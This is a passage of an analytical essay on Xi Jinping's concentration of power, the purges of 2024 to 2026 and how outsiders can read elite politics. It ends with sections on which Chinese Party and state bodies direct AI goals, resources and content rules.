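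Xi's colleagues on the new committee were Li Qiang, Zhao Leji, Wang Huning, Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang and Li Xi. Li Qiang, Cai Qi and Ding had all worked under Xi in the provinces or Shanghai. Li Qiang became premier without having served as a vice-premier, the usual preparation. The 2017 committee had still included members of Hu's and Jiang's networks.

Frantz and her co-authors had described how a leader's early gains in personal power make later ones easier. Hun Sen took more than three decades to turn Cambodia's ruling party from a real participant in decisions into his own instrument. Xi also moved in steps, but faster. A colleague who objected in 2016 to his being named the "core" leader would have been objecting only to a title, and by 2022 few people who might have objected still had seats in the leadership.

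### Why nobody objects in a commission

Besides these changes to Xi's titles and tenure, the setting in which leaders make decisions also changed. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies the careers of China's elite, described this change in a podcast interview with Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*.

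According to Shih, all members of the Standing Committee, including the general secretary, are notionally equal in Party rank. Shih says that when they decided policy together, they debated it and sometimes overturned the general secretary's position. Xi then moved most decisions into the leading small groups and commissions, which are always chaired by the most senior person present. Usually only one other member, such as the premier, has a similar rank, and the rest are vice-premiers, ministers or provincial governors. Shih says these lower-ranking members would never debate a policy with Xi.

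Xi receives a briefing book with the policy options before each meeting, and his choice becomes policy. Shih estimates that Xi and his colleagues spend about 270 days a year in meetings. Politburo members have also lost the independence they once had in their own fields, since a member who stalls now risks a purge.

The argument is persuasive, though Shih gives no example of a dispute that a commission suppressed. It also mixes two causes, rank and informal power. Rank explains why a minister stays silent but not why the premier does, and Shih says the premier wouldn't dare to disagree either, because Xi is so powerful informally. Hu also chaired small groups, on foreign affairs and Taiwan, and remained a weak leader. So chairing these bodies probably strengthens a leader mainly when officials already fear him.

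Some members are senior, since Xi's deputies on the reform group came from the Standing Committee. Officials who cannot argue in the meeting can still influence the decision by leaving options out of the briefing book. Xi decides, but only among the options they have left him, and he must rely on them more as he makes decisions in more fields.

### The Fifth Plenum of October 2026

The plenum of October 2026, which met after purges had thinned the Central Committee, added another doctrine, "Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building". According to the plenum's communiqué, it grew out of new ideas that the Central Committee under Xi had developed on how to build a Marxist party that governs for the long term. The communiqué described the doctrine as part of Xi's general Thought and a "crystallization" of the Party's collective wisdom.

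Xi set out an early version of Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building in 2023, and it got its title at a meeting on 15 June 2026, four months before the Fifth Plenum, according to HK01's *解讀五中全會｜《決議》九大看點 紀監委權力加大強化* (2026). There were already separate Xi Thoughts on the economy, law, diplomacy and the environment. The new one covers the Party, including the discipline and selection of its officials. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, in *中, 5중전회서 장유샤등 33명 당적 박탈 확정…‘시진핑 당건설 사상’ 명시*, describes it as a theoretical basis for one-man rule. That may overstate the effect of one more label, because a plenum can name a doctrine without changing the Party constitution, and Xi already had the power to set the Party's discipline.

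The plenum also adopted a long resolution on Party discipline, reproduced in HK01's *五中全會《決定》全文公布*, that repeats the Two Establishments in full. The drafting process fits Shih's account quite well. Xi's speech to the plenum, published in HK01's *五中全會｜習近平關於《決定》的說明全文*, describes a drafting group that he headed, with Wang Huning, Cai Qi and Li Xi as his deputies. The Standing Committee discussed the draft three times and the Politburo twice, so four of the seven Standing Committee members were reviewing a text whose drafting they had led. The leadership also asked provinces, ministries and some retired leaders for their views, but Xi's group controlled the draft.

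### The official case for unified leadership

The Party says these changes protect the unified leadership of the Central Committee, and that Xi's position serves the same end. The 2026 communiqué describes the Party he inherited as suffering from "weak, hollow, and watered-down Party leadership" and lax discipline.

Shirk, a critic of Xi, agrees with much of this diagnosis. Under Hu, senior leaders avoided questioning each other for fear of a split, and each protected the ministries and industries in his field. Policies clashed and corruption spread. Bo Xilai, the Party secretary of Chongqing, campaigned openly for a place at the top, and neither Hu nor the Standing Committee stopped him. He lost his post only after his police chief fled to an American consulate in February 2012 with information about the murder of a British businessman. Many in the elite and the public then welcomed a more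 forceful leader.

These failures are a good reason to have a general secretary who can overrule a minister or discipline a Politburo member, and commissions that make ministries cooperate. They are a much weaker reason to remove a term limit, because a leader with all of Xi's authority could have repaired the Party in ten years and then stepped down.

A better point for the official side is that Xi has worked through the Party's organisations. The Indian Express' *CPC plenum shifts spotlight inward, to party purges, discipline* (2026) contrasts him with Mao, who could mobilise his personal authority against the Party apparatus. Xi needs that apparatus to carry out his orders. The 2026 resolution also defends collective decision-making by requiring leading bodies to discuss and decide all major issues together, with the top official, the "number one", speaking last. It forbids Party secretaries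 to replace a collective decision with their own opinion, and bars officials from demanding loyalty to the "number one" at each level. HK01's commentary notes that the Party has rarely put such emphasis on internal democracy in the past decade or so.

These rules are aimed mainly at provincial, city and ministry leaders, many of whom have lost their posts over corruption. To enforce them, each discipline commission must report to the one above it, at least every six months, on how the "number one" at its own level uses his power. Nobody ranks above the general secretary to receive such a report. So the resolution may well make decision-making more collective in a county without changing Xi's position.

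### What a successor could undo

Formally, most of the changes are easy to reverse.

| Change | Where it is recorded | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Core status and the Two Upholds | Party constitution and disciplinary regulations | A Party congress; the leadership can revise the regulations sooner |
| Xi Thought | Party and state constitutions | A Party congress, and two-thirds of the legislature |
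| No term limit for the president | State constitution | Two-thirds of the legislature |
| Two Establishments | Central Committee resolutions | The Central Committee, by a new resolution |
| Third term and retirement age | No document | A leader who retires on time |
| Decisions in commissions | No rule that requires it | The chairman, by returning decisions to the Standing Committee |

The Party has reversed written rules quickly before. In 1987 it removed the Party groups inside ministries to separate Party work from government. After the Tiananmen protests it revised its constitution again and restored them. Restoring the presidential term limit could be as quick as abolishing it was, but would achieve little by itself, because a leader could still keep his Party and military posts. To bind himself, a successor would have to write term limits for the general secretary and the military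 chairman into the Party constitution, which neither Deng nor Hu did.

The parts that name Xi are likely to disappear first. A new leader would have no reason to keep a duty to uphold Xi's core position, and he can drop the phrase or put his own name in it. Deleting Xi Thought would be more awkward, though the Party has done something similar. Its 1956 congress took Mao Zedong Thought out of the Party constitution while Mao was still chairman, and the 1969 congress put it back. A successor could also leave the text alone, add his own doctrine and let officials stop quoting Xi's.

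The commissions and the lack of term limits would serve the next leader as well as they serve Xi, so he would have a reason to keep them. He might give up these advantages if he came to power among rivals of equal standing who demanded this in return for their support. Shirk thinks resentment among politicians who have lost their security could push the system back towards collective leadership, with Deng's warnings of 1980 as a rallying point.

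It would be much harder to do any of this while Xi is in office. The Central Committee elects the leader, but he appoints its members to their jobs, an arrangement Shirk calls "reciprocal accountability". She compares it with the Vatican, where the pope appoints the cardinals. But a cardinal keeps his vote in papal elections until he is 80, whereas a Central Committee member can lose his at any time.

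## Reading elite power from outside: the rumours and purges of 2024 to 2026

Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore estimates in The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* that the Party has expelled about a fifth of the full members elected to the Central Committee in 2022. Some analysts take the purges as proof that nobody can resist Xi, while others think they suggest he feels insecure. Over the same period, rumours spread that Xi was ill or that his generals had taken power from him.

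Outsiders cannot watch the leadership at work, and they have fewer sources than they used to. Kardon (2025), in a collection of essays for the Carnegie Endowment, describes closed archives, biased or missing data, and Chinese scholars and officials who are harder to meet and less frank. Insiders may not know much more, so their leaks may be guesses too. According to Brookings' *Assessing China's Fourth Plenum*, investigators probably work in such secrecy that many Central Committee members have little idea why some colleagues fell and others survived.

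### What outsiders can see

Official reports list the Standing Committee in order of rank, so a change in the order would be significant. But rank can lag behind power, as it did in 1980, when Hua Guofeng still headed the Party although Deng was already more powerful. The lists usually arrange the rest of the Politburo by the number of strokes in each surname, so their order doesn't indicate influence.

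Official wording and newspaper space are easier to measure, because the layout and vocabulary of People's Daily change little and researchers can count how often it names each leader. These counts show whom the propaganda authorities are promoting, while a title missing from one article is much weaker evidence. Even so, a leader could lose arguments in private for some time before the headlines changed.

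After each plenum, the communiqué gives the number of full and alternate members present, but no names or reasons for absences. Some absent members may be ill, and one full member had died before the plenum of October 2025. Even when a missing person is named, the absence is hard to interpret. According to Brookings, five senior officers rumoured to be missing before that plenum had been purged, but at least 17 others had not. A year later, 42 of the 44 full members with military ties elected in 2022 had been purged or had disappeared, according to a count by Neil Thomas of the Asia Society and his colleagues in The Korea Times' *What to know about China's plenum* (2026). Some of the rumours that looked false in 2025 may therefore only have been early.

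Appointments can give an earlier warning. Alternates normally fill vacant seats in the order of the votes they won at the congress. In October 2025 the leadership promoted 11 alternates and skipped eight who ranked above them. One of the eight, the Party secretary of Xi'an, came under investigation soon afterwards. But analysts can read too much into an appointment. General Zhang Shengmin became a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission at the same plenum without the usual Politburo seat, and the Brookings analysts saw this as a sign that Xi lacked confidence in him. He got the seat a year later. According to Thomas, quoted in Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*, this was the first promotion to the Politburo outside a congress since 1994.

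An expulsion is the firmest evidence that an official has lost power, but it comes late, and the usual charge of "serious violations of discipline and law" explains little. Liu Jianchao, who ran the Party's relations with foreign parties, disappeared from public view in August 2025, and the Party did not confirm his case until October 2026. Most of the expulsions ratified that month were already known, according to Rediff's *Xi continues culling party leaders* (2026). The number announced at a plenum is therefore a count of cases the Party has closed, many of them against officials who lost power long before.

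### The stroke rumour of July 2024

Around the time of the Third Plenum in mid-July 2024, Xinhua withdrew a long feature that praised Xi as a "reformer". Observers cited by Chinascope thought the Central Committee's General Office must have ordered it, so its removal looked to them like a sign of trouble at the top. Outsiders did not know why Xinhua withdrew it. Ta Kung Pao, a pro-Party newspaper in Hong Kong, left its own front-page report on the feature online.

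A rumour then spread that Xi had suffered a stroke at the Third Plenum. investingLive's *There are unconfirmed rumours that Chinese President Xi Jinping had a stroke* (2024) traced it to the YouTube channel of Jennifer Zeng, a dissident who had earlier spread rumours of a coup and of Xi's arrest. Users of X and Facebook shared a photograph of him grimacing with his eyes closed, but VERA Files' *Netizens fall for misleading Xi Jinping stroke photo* (2024) found that it was from March and showed him just after taking a drink. According to SinoInsider's *At Third Plenum, CCP Opts for Political Control Over Economic Liberalization* (2024), state television then broadcast footage of Xi speaking at the plenum and paying his respects at Vietnam's embassy on 20 July after the death of the country's Party leader.

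The stroke rumour died within days because footage of Xi could disprove it. The claim that he had lost power was harder to test and lasted much longer. In December 2024 PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, published articles praising "collective leadership". SinoInsider's *Xi is 'Losing Power.' Or is He?* recounts that some observers called this a direct challenge to one-man rule. But the Party constitution requires collective decisions, so the newspaper might well have used the phrase even if Xi's position were entirely secure.

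### The rumours of summer 2025

Xi disappeared from public view for about two weeks from 21 May 2025. India TV's *Is Xi Jinping losing control?* (2025) called it the longest unexplained absence of his presidency. He reappeared on 4 June with the president of Belarus and spoke to Donald Trump by telephone the next day. In July he missed the annual summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies for the first time and sent Premier Li Qiang to Brazil instead. Around then the Politburo discussed new rules for the Party's central commissions, which some commentators thought would limit his power.

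Commentators built these events into a story about a transfer of power. Firstpost reported a version in which General Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman of the military commission, had the backing of Party figures loyal to Hu Jintao, and the former Standing Committee member Wang Yang was preparing to succeed Xi. Chinascope relayed another, in which Zhang and the former premier Wen Jiabao planned for Xi to step down at the Fourth Plenum, with Wang leading the Party temporarily and Hu Chunhua becoming premier. Some Chinese sources cited a social media account that claimed links to Russian intelligence.

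Willy Lam, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, made a more moderate claim. He told Asia Sentinel's *Analysts Speculate Xi is Losing Power* that Xi would probably stay in office for several years but become more of a figurehead. He also wrote that official media were mentioning Xi less and less, a claim others could check. Lingua Sinica's *Is Xi's Grip Holding?* (2025) counted front-page headlines in People's Daily for the second quarters of 2024 and 2025. Xi's total fell from 177 to 157 and Li Qiang's from 45 to 43, but the June 2025 data were incomplete. For the whole of 2025, the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, found Xi in nearly 600 People's Daily headlines, more than three times as many as Li.

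Other analysts had already objected that the evidence was thin. Rumours of a challenge to Xi appear nearly every summer, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Power, Policy and Party Control*, and a similar coup story in 2022 proved false that autumn, when he filled the leadership with loyalists. The paper attributed the missed trips to Xi now trusting his deputies enough to delegate travel. The Lowy Institute's *China coup rumours* (2025) pointed out that the falls of leaders under Mao were obvious. Liu Shaoqi ended up under house arrest, and Lin Biao died in a plane crash while fleeing the country. *Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from Lam's own think tank, found no visible sign that Xi's authority had meaningfully eroded.

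Xi kept all his posts at the Fourth Plenum of 20 to 23 October 2025, and neither Wang Yang nor Hu Chunhua returned. Three months later the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, who was rumoured to have taken power from Xi.

The rumours were right that senior officers linked to Xi were falling. They may also have been right that Zhang was in conflict with him, since the official charges against Zhang include disloyalty. But they were wrong about who would win. Some specialists made a similar mistake. In December 2025, Dessein and Roctus (2025) thought that Zhang had further strengthened his influence over Xi's allies, in *The (In)Auspicious Number Four*.

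### From seven commanders to two

The military purge began in 2023 in the Rocket Force, which controls China's ballistic missiles, and spread to weapons procurement, the defence ministry and the high command. It removed five of the seven members appointed to the military commission in 2022.

| Member | Role | First public sign | Formal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Disappeared in 2023 | Lost his post in October 2023 |
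| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Disappeared in November 2024 | Left the commission in June 2025, expelled in October 2025 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Absent from March 2025 | Expelled in October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Investigation announced in January 2026 | Expelled in September 2026 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff | Investigation announced in January 2026 | Expelled in September 2026 |

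He Weidong sat on the Politburo and had earlier led the command responsible for operations against Taiwan. He and Miao Hua had both served in the 31st Group Army in Fujian, where Xi worked from 1985 to 2002, and observers noted their fast rise, according to Infobae's *Quiénes son los generales y funcionarios expulsados del Partido Comunista Chino* (2025). He Weidong disappeared in March 2025 without explanation. On 17 October the defence ministry announced that he and eight other senior officers had been expelled, and accused them of crimes involving extremely large sums of money. He was the first serving vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission known to have been expelled from both the Party and the military, according to CNA's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair*.

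Zhang Youxia's case was more political. He was 75, had fought in border clashes with Vietnam, and had long been one of Xi's closest military allies. China has two military commissions, one belonging to the Party and one to the state, with almost identical members. The legislature's standing committee removed Zhang and Liu Zhenli from the state commission on 28 August 2026. Earlier that week, PLA Daily had accused them of undermining Xi's authority and weakening the Party's control of the armed forces (Mahmud, *China removes 2 top generals from highest military body*, 2026). On 21 September the Politburo expelled them after approving the Party commission's reports on their cases (Xinhua, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military*, 2026). By then the Party commission's only active members were Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the military's chief discipline official, so the men's accusers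 had also written the findings. The charge of disloyalty is therefore weak evidence of what Zhang did, though it shows what Xi wanted other officers to fear.

Attendance at plenums fell as the purges went on, from 364 full and alternate members at the Third Plenum to 315 at the Fourth and 279 at the Fifth. At the Fourth, 168 of the 205 full members and 147 of the 171 alternates attended. At the Fifth, 162 full members and 117 alternates did. More than a quarter of the 376 people elected in 2022 were absent from the Fifth, the highest rate since Mao's death.

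The drop from 168 to 162 full members understates the turnover, because the 11 alternates promoted in 2025 probably counted as full members in 2026. If all 11 attended, only 151 of the 162 had also been full members at the previous plenum. Those promotions would also explain 11 of the 30 alternates missing from the count.

The Fifth Plenum ratified 33 expulsions, up from 14 a year earlier, and 16 of the 33 were military cases. The 33 expulsions brought the total for Xi's third term to 51, compared with 35 in his first term and five in his second, according to Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri*, which drew on BBC reporting. Ma Xingrui, a former Party secretary of Xinjiang, became the third sitting Politburo member to fall this term, after He and Zhang. The Indian Express' *In the name of discipline, Xi has centralised power further* points out that the list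 also included two successive directors of the military commission's General Office, which acts as Xi's military secretariat.

### Dominance or insecurity

Those who see Xi as dominant start from what he was able to do. The Brookings analysts argued in 2025 that nobody had visibly moved against him, and that he still controlled officials but was losing patience with them. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences*, that Xi seems willing to accept short-term disruption to make the Party more resilient. She sees the campaign as now less about removing rivals than about building a disciplined system that can carry his priorities beyond one set of leaders.

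The campaign's breadth supports her view. Discipline bodies punished 680,000 people in the first nine months of 2026, roughly the pace of 2024, and only 105 of them held provincial or ministerial rank or above. A leader who only wanted to eliminate rivals wouldn't need to punish so many junior officials. Chen Gang adds that the Party as a whole endorsed Xi's campaign by ratifying the expulsions. This is a weaker point, because a member who voted against them would have risked his own place.

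Others stress Xi's insecurity. Chong Ja Ian, a scholar at Carnegie China quoted by the BBC, thinks the campaign now serves to maintain authority and that its scale will depend on how safe Xi feels, not on the real level of corruption. Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias of Brookings wrote before the Fifth Plenum that Xi can replace the purged men but not the lost trust, and warned that he could become more isolated, according to Infobae. Jamestown Foundation's *Late Stalinism in Beijing* compares the system to Stalin's last years, with personal control at its maximum while expertise, honest advice and orderly succession planning suffer. Shanaz (2026), in *Is Xi Jinping in Control for the Fourth Term?*, likewise thinks the purges have concentrated power in Xi's hands while creating insecurity at the top.

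These two readings, one mainly about Xi's power and the other about his motives, are compatible because a leader can fear his generals and still be able to sack them all. Both conflict with the claim that somebody else carried out the purges at Xi's expense. Lam made this claim in October 2025, when he told Asia Sentinel (*Xi Retains Leadership After Power Struggle*) that hostile factions, including Zhang Youxia's, had brought down generals close to Xi. Analysts at the Cercius Group, a Canadian consultancy, said it was unclear whether Xi or Zhang had the upper hand in the military.

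Zhang's fall is hard to fit into Lam's account. Lam could answer that Xi won a close fight, and nothing public rules that out. But in that case Xi's loss of power was temporary, and he came out with fewer rivals.

The power to dismiss people is also different from the power to make them obey. In a speech published in October 2026, Xi complained that officials ignore or misapply some directives, and that some profess loyalty while acting on their own. Thomas and his Asia Society colleagues warn against mistaking Xi's dominance for omnipotence.

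### How much a purge should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change an opinion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that Xi is losing control. Out of 1,000 imaginary cases like China, the leader would be losing control in 100 and secure in 900.

Suppose a sign appears in 60% of the cases where the leader is losing control and 20% of the others, making it three times as likely if he is in trouble. It would then appear in 60 of the 100 cases where he is losing control and 180 of the 900 where he is not. Of the 240 cases with the sign, 60, or 25%, involve a leader losing control. The analyst should become much more worried but still think Xi is probably secure.

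Suppose instead that the sign appears in 40% of both groups. That gives 40 cases out of 400, which is still 10%. Even if the sign makes headlines around the world, the analyst has learned nothing from it about Xi's position.

The purge of senior generals is probably close to this second case. It may come from a dominant leader whom nobody can stop, or from a frightened one who thinks his generals will act first. Low attendance at a plenum follows from the purges, so it adds almost no further evidence.

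Analysts can also count one piece of evidence several times. In the same invented example, three independent reports, each three times as likely if Xi is in trouble than if he is not, would raise the probability of trouble from 10% to 75%. If all three come from one YouTube video, the figure should stay at 25%, as it would with a single report. It should be lower still if the person who made the video predicts a coup every year, because the video is then weaker evidence.

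### Which signals are worth watching

A two-week absence or a missed summit is weak evidence that a leader is losing power, because secure leaders also fall ill, rest and delegate. Counting favourable words in a policy document is not much more reliable. The Cercius analysts found eight uses of "reform" in the Fourth Plenum's report and concluded that Xi may have had to make extensive compromises. Lam, who also thought Xi had been weakened, read the same document as a continuation of Xi's own Soviet-style economic line.

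Signs that a dominant leader could not allow, or could allow only by weakening himself, are more useful. One is the loss of an important post, as when a plenum dismissed Zhao Ziyang in 1989. Giving up the presidency would be a poor test, because Xi might do that just to avoid foreign travel. Another useful sign would be a plenum communiqué without the phrase that places Xi at the core, because his office controls the drafting. A long rise in headlines about another leader, with fewer about Xi, would also count.

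The fall of someone very close to Xi is informative only if we know who gained from it. The Lowy analysis said in July 2025 that moves against Cai Qi or Ding Xuexiang would suggest trouble for Xi, and both still sit on the Standing Committee. The Brookings analysts included Zhang Youxia among the lieutenants whose fall could signal a backlash against Xi or provoke his anger. Zhang fell, and the officer who rose was the discipline chief who had been running Xi's purge of the military. This outcome was much more likely if Xi was in charge. If it was three times as likely, the invented 10% would drop to about 3.6%.

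The five empty seats on the military commission could provide the next test. Xi left them vacant in October 2026, perhaps to avoid vetting the same officers twice within a year, and the 2027 congress is the natural time to fill them. If the new members have their own following in the army and do not obviously owe Xi their jobs, that would suggest he had to bargain. Analysts would need to name the officers Xi would not choose before the congress, which is difficult because he has purged so many officers he chose himself.

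## Who controls AI in China today

Outsiders know more about how China governs AI than about how its generals fall. The bodies involved publish plans and rules, and their heads give speeches. To judge who is in control, it helps to split control into four powers, each with its own test:

- who decides what AI systems are for
- who can direct companies and computing power, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models
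- who writes the rules on what models may say
- who can stop a system that is already running.

Different people can hold these powers. For example, an official who can order a chatbot offline may have no say over which company gets the best chips, and a leader who sets the goals may have to leave nearly all other decisions to people he has never met.

### The bodies and the people who run them

| Body | Head | Role in AI |
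|---|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission (Party) | Ding Xuexiang | Oversees the drive for self-reliance in technology |
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (Party) | Xi Jinping | Sets policy on online content and cybersecurity |
| The cyberspace commission's office, which is also the state's Cyberspace Administration | Zhuang Rongwen | Regulates online services, models and AI agents day to day |
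| State Council and its ministries | Premier Li Qiang | Industrial plans, funding and data centres |
| Central Military Commission | Xi Jinping | AI in the armed forces |

The Party created the science commission in March 2023 but did not reveal who led it until June 2024, when Ding addressed a national conference as its head. In the South China Morning Post report *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, Zheng took this as a sign that Xi was delegating more in his third term. Ding still had the title in January 2025, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges promotion of sci-tech advancements* (2025). Xinhua's reports on him in July and October 2026 identify him only as a Standing Committee member and vice-premier. But he was still passing the leadership's instructions to scientists and discussing AI policy with foreign business leaders,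 so he probably still runs the commission.

Shih also told Patel that Xi chairs the cyberspace commission and that Ding has headed its office since 2022. The claim about Ding is wrong today. The Cyberspace Administration's report of a meeting on 10 November 2026 names Zhuang Rongwen as director of both the Party office and the state agency. Shih may have confused the commission's office with the Central Committee's General Office, which Ding was running in October 2022, according to Xinhua's *Brief introductions of members of CPC central leading bodies* (2022). Shih expected AI to fall under the cyberspace commission and concluded that Ding would be in charge of it. If Shih is right about where AI belongs, the line of command runs from Xi to Zhuang, and Ding has less power over AI than the interview suggests.

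Zhuang's office is both a Party body and a government agency. The State Council appoints its deputy directors, most recently in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026). Zhuang is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, so the official who regulates chatbots also helps run the Party's messaging.

Ding owes his position to Xi's trust. He trained as an engineer in metal forging, and Shih says Ding worked directly under Xi for only one year, when Xi was Party secretary of Shanghai. In 2013 Ding moved to Beijing as second-in-command of Xi's personal office, and from 2017 he ran the staff who manage Xi's daily work. Shih asked people in Shanghai why Xi trusts him so much, and none of them knew.

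Ding's post is a rare chance to see whether a commission keeps its power when Xi doesn't chair it. The public evidence is thin, but it suggests that Ding's authority depends on Xi. On 8 July 2026 Xi told a gathering of scientists to speed up self-reliance in technology, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026). The next day Ding told members of China's two national academies to study Xi's speech and carry out the Party centre's plans, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He credited past successes to the centre with Xi as its core. Every senior official has to use such phrases, so they are weak evidence, but Ding also presented his own priorities as a way of putting Xi's speech into practice.

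### What the systems are for

Xi sets the official aims of AI policy, though he often adopts ideas that officials had already proposed. On 25 April 2025 he chaired a Politburo study session on AI. At these sessions an outside expert lectures, the leaders ask questions and Xi makes closing remarks, which Shih says become policy. The Politburo had held an earlier session on AI in October 2018, and according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, AI is the only frontier technology it has studied twice.

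Xi told the Politburo to concentrate national efforts on advanced chips and basic software, so that foreign governments could not cut off China's AI. He wanted companies to lead research, and he gave priority to practical applications. He also said that AI brought "unprecedented" risks, and called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought this was Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then.

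Ministries acted quickly on the session. In June 2025 the industry ministry met to study Xi's instructions and told its units to plan the development of large models and use them in key industries, according to Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025). In August the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and government, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

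On 9 October 2026 the Central Committee and the State Council (2026), in *Opinions on Developing New Productive Forces*, ordered officials to carry out AI Plus in full. The document repeats Xi's three-part formula of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Reuters (2026) notes that Xi also introduced the phrase "new productive forces", in 2023. Xi's remarks at a study session became a joint Party and government order within eighteen months.

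But the formula did not start with Xi. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, told DigiChina that similar mechanisms appeared in 2021 ethics guidelines and in a national emergency plan revised in February 2025. The State Council had also published its national AI plan in July 2017, more than a year before the Politburo's first session on AI. This fits Shih's account of the briefing book. Officials suggest many ideas, and Xi's choice can turn one of them into national policy.

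Xi's aims are also vague enough that experts disagree about them. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded from the 2025 session that China hopes to win by adopting AI widely, not by racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most mental work. The Jamestown Foundation read the same session as a tacit endorsement of AGI. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted that the official account mentioned neither AGI nor large language models. Xi's words can support both readings, so ministries and companies can pursue either aim and claim to follow him.

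On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time (Vaid 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). His theme was a fairer system of global AI governance (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). The first of his four general observations supported open-source development and shared technology (Xinhua 2026, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*). He also asked how people can get along with thinking machines, and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. He left the answers to the whole international community (*Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* 2026).

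The speech was mainly diplomatic, but officials at home still had to treat it as guidance. In an article for the journal *China Cyberspace*, Zhuang (2026) wrote that the speech had developed Xi's ideas on cyberspace and shown the way forward. Zhuang also named risks more concrete than Xi's questions, including algorithms that nobody can inspect and AI agents that break into computer systems on their own. A regulator can therefore decide quite a lot while claiming only to apply what Xi said.

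The armed forces have a separate chain of command. Chinese military analysts discuss "intelligentised warfare", which includes using AI to influence the will of enemy leaders, according to The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024). Xi's formal authority is greatest over the military because, as chairman of the military commission, he can decide without a vote. But he may well be less able to check what he is told there, since he has purged most of the commanders who could have advised him.

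### Chips, money and companies

No body below Xi seems able to command all the resources a very large AI project would need. Patel asked Shih to imagine that DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose models caught up with much of the American frontier in early 2025, needed every AI chip Huawei could make, plus land and electricity. Shih replied that several leaders would have to share the decision. Power and data centres fall to the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, which might bring in Premier Li Qiang or He Lifeng, the vice-premier for finance. If the computing centres were in the Gulf states, the foreign policy apparatus would also have a say.

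Xi could avoid this bargaining by giving Ding authority over everything or by creating a new organisation. This is Shih's judgement about a hypothetical case, and he thought the existing structure was coping well enough with the data centres under construction. But Ding's rank supports the judgement. The Wire China notes that he is sixth in the Standing Committee's ranking, well below the premier. Only Xi outranks everyone whose agreement such a project would need.

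The ministries do control a lot of money. The planning agency announced a guidance fund of 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) in March 2025. Shih says that when a robotics or chip company asks a state bank for a loan, the bank can ask an expert group at the industry ministry whether the technology is real. So officials far below the Politburo help decide which companies grow, and Xi probably never hears of most of their choices.

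Companies choose much of the technical direction themselves. The October 2026 guidelines tell officials to let strong private firms lead major national research projects, and to turn some companies' own projects into national ones. Loke thinks the leadership accepts that the market rather than the government delivers breakthroughs, and has therefore avoided putting most of its resources behind a few AGI companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Shih believes that most of its money came from private investors.

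The Jamestown Foundation reports that in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Xi's published remarks to the Politburo that April had mentioned neither. So a company can announce a more ambitious goal than Xi has announced, at least while its goal is compatible with his. The leadership can withdraw this freedom, as it did with technology platforms after 2020.

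Local governments were often ahead of the central government in promoting artificial general intelligence (AGI). The city of Beijing backed an AGI institute in 2020, together with two national ministries, and in 2023 adopted measures to pool computing power and look for new routes to AGI. Later that year Inner Mongolia held an AGI competition that attracted more than 120 companies. Anhui province hosted another with over 300 teams and offered winners subsidies if they set up there. In April 2025 Shanghai launched a programme that divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. These local programmes used the term AGI while Xi still avoided it in his published remarks on AI.

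Much of the money for local projects is borrowed, and Shih points out that Beijing has to authorise the debt. He thinks local governments have become far more dependent on the centre since the land market collapsed in 2022 and they lost a large source of income. The October 2026 guidelines tighten control further by telling officials to avoid "swarm-like" rushes into fashionable sectors and holding those responsible for major losses from blind investment to account, according to Reuters. They also tell local governments to choose AI projects that suit their own conditions, so mayors still have a choice but now take more of the blame for a bad project. That may make them more cautious, or encourage them to copy whatever Beijing has just praised.

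### Whose values the models uphold

Chinese regulators require AI-generated content to "reflect core socialist values" and forbid content that subverts state power, according to The Strategist. Companies train their models to comply and check the answers. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built a test of how well Chinese models comply, and ByteDance's Doubao-Pro performed best. Shih expects companies to keep employing people to check content, however well they train their models, because the Party is so afraid of subversive material.

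Hu Jintao listed the core socialist values in his report to the 2012 Party congress, before Xi became leader. There are twelve, including prosperity, democracy, harmony and patriotism, and none refers to a leader. As worded, the rule therefore protects the Party and its state, and a successor to Xi could keep it unchanged.

The values are so broad, however, that their meaning for a chatbot depends on who interprets them, which is largely Zhuang's office. At the November 2026 meeting, he told about 300 officials to grasp the significance of the Two Establishments, carry out the Two Upholds and study Xi's new Thought on Party building. In an article for the Party journal *Qiushi*, Zhuang (2026) called Xi's speeches the fundamental guide for governing the internet. A regulator working under these instructions is unlikely to accept a model that recites the twelve values but criticises Xi.

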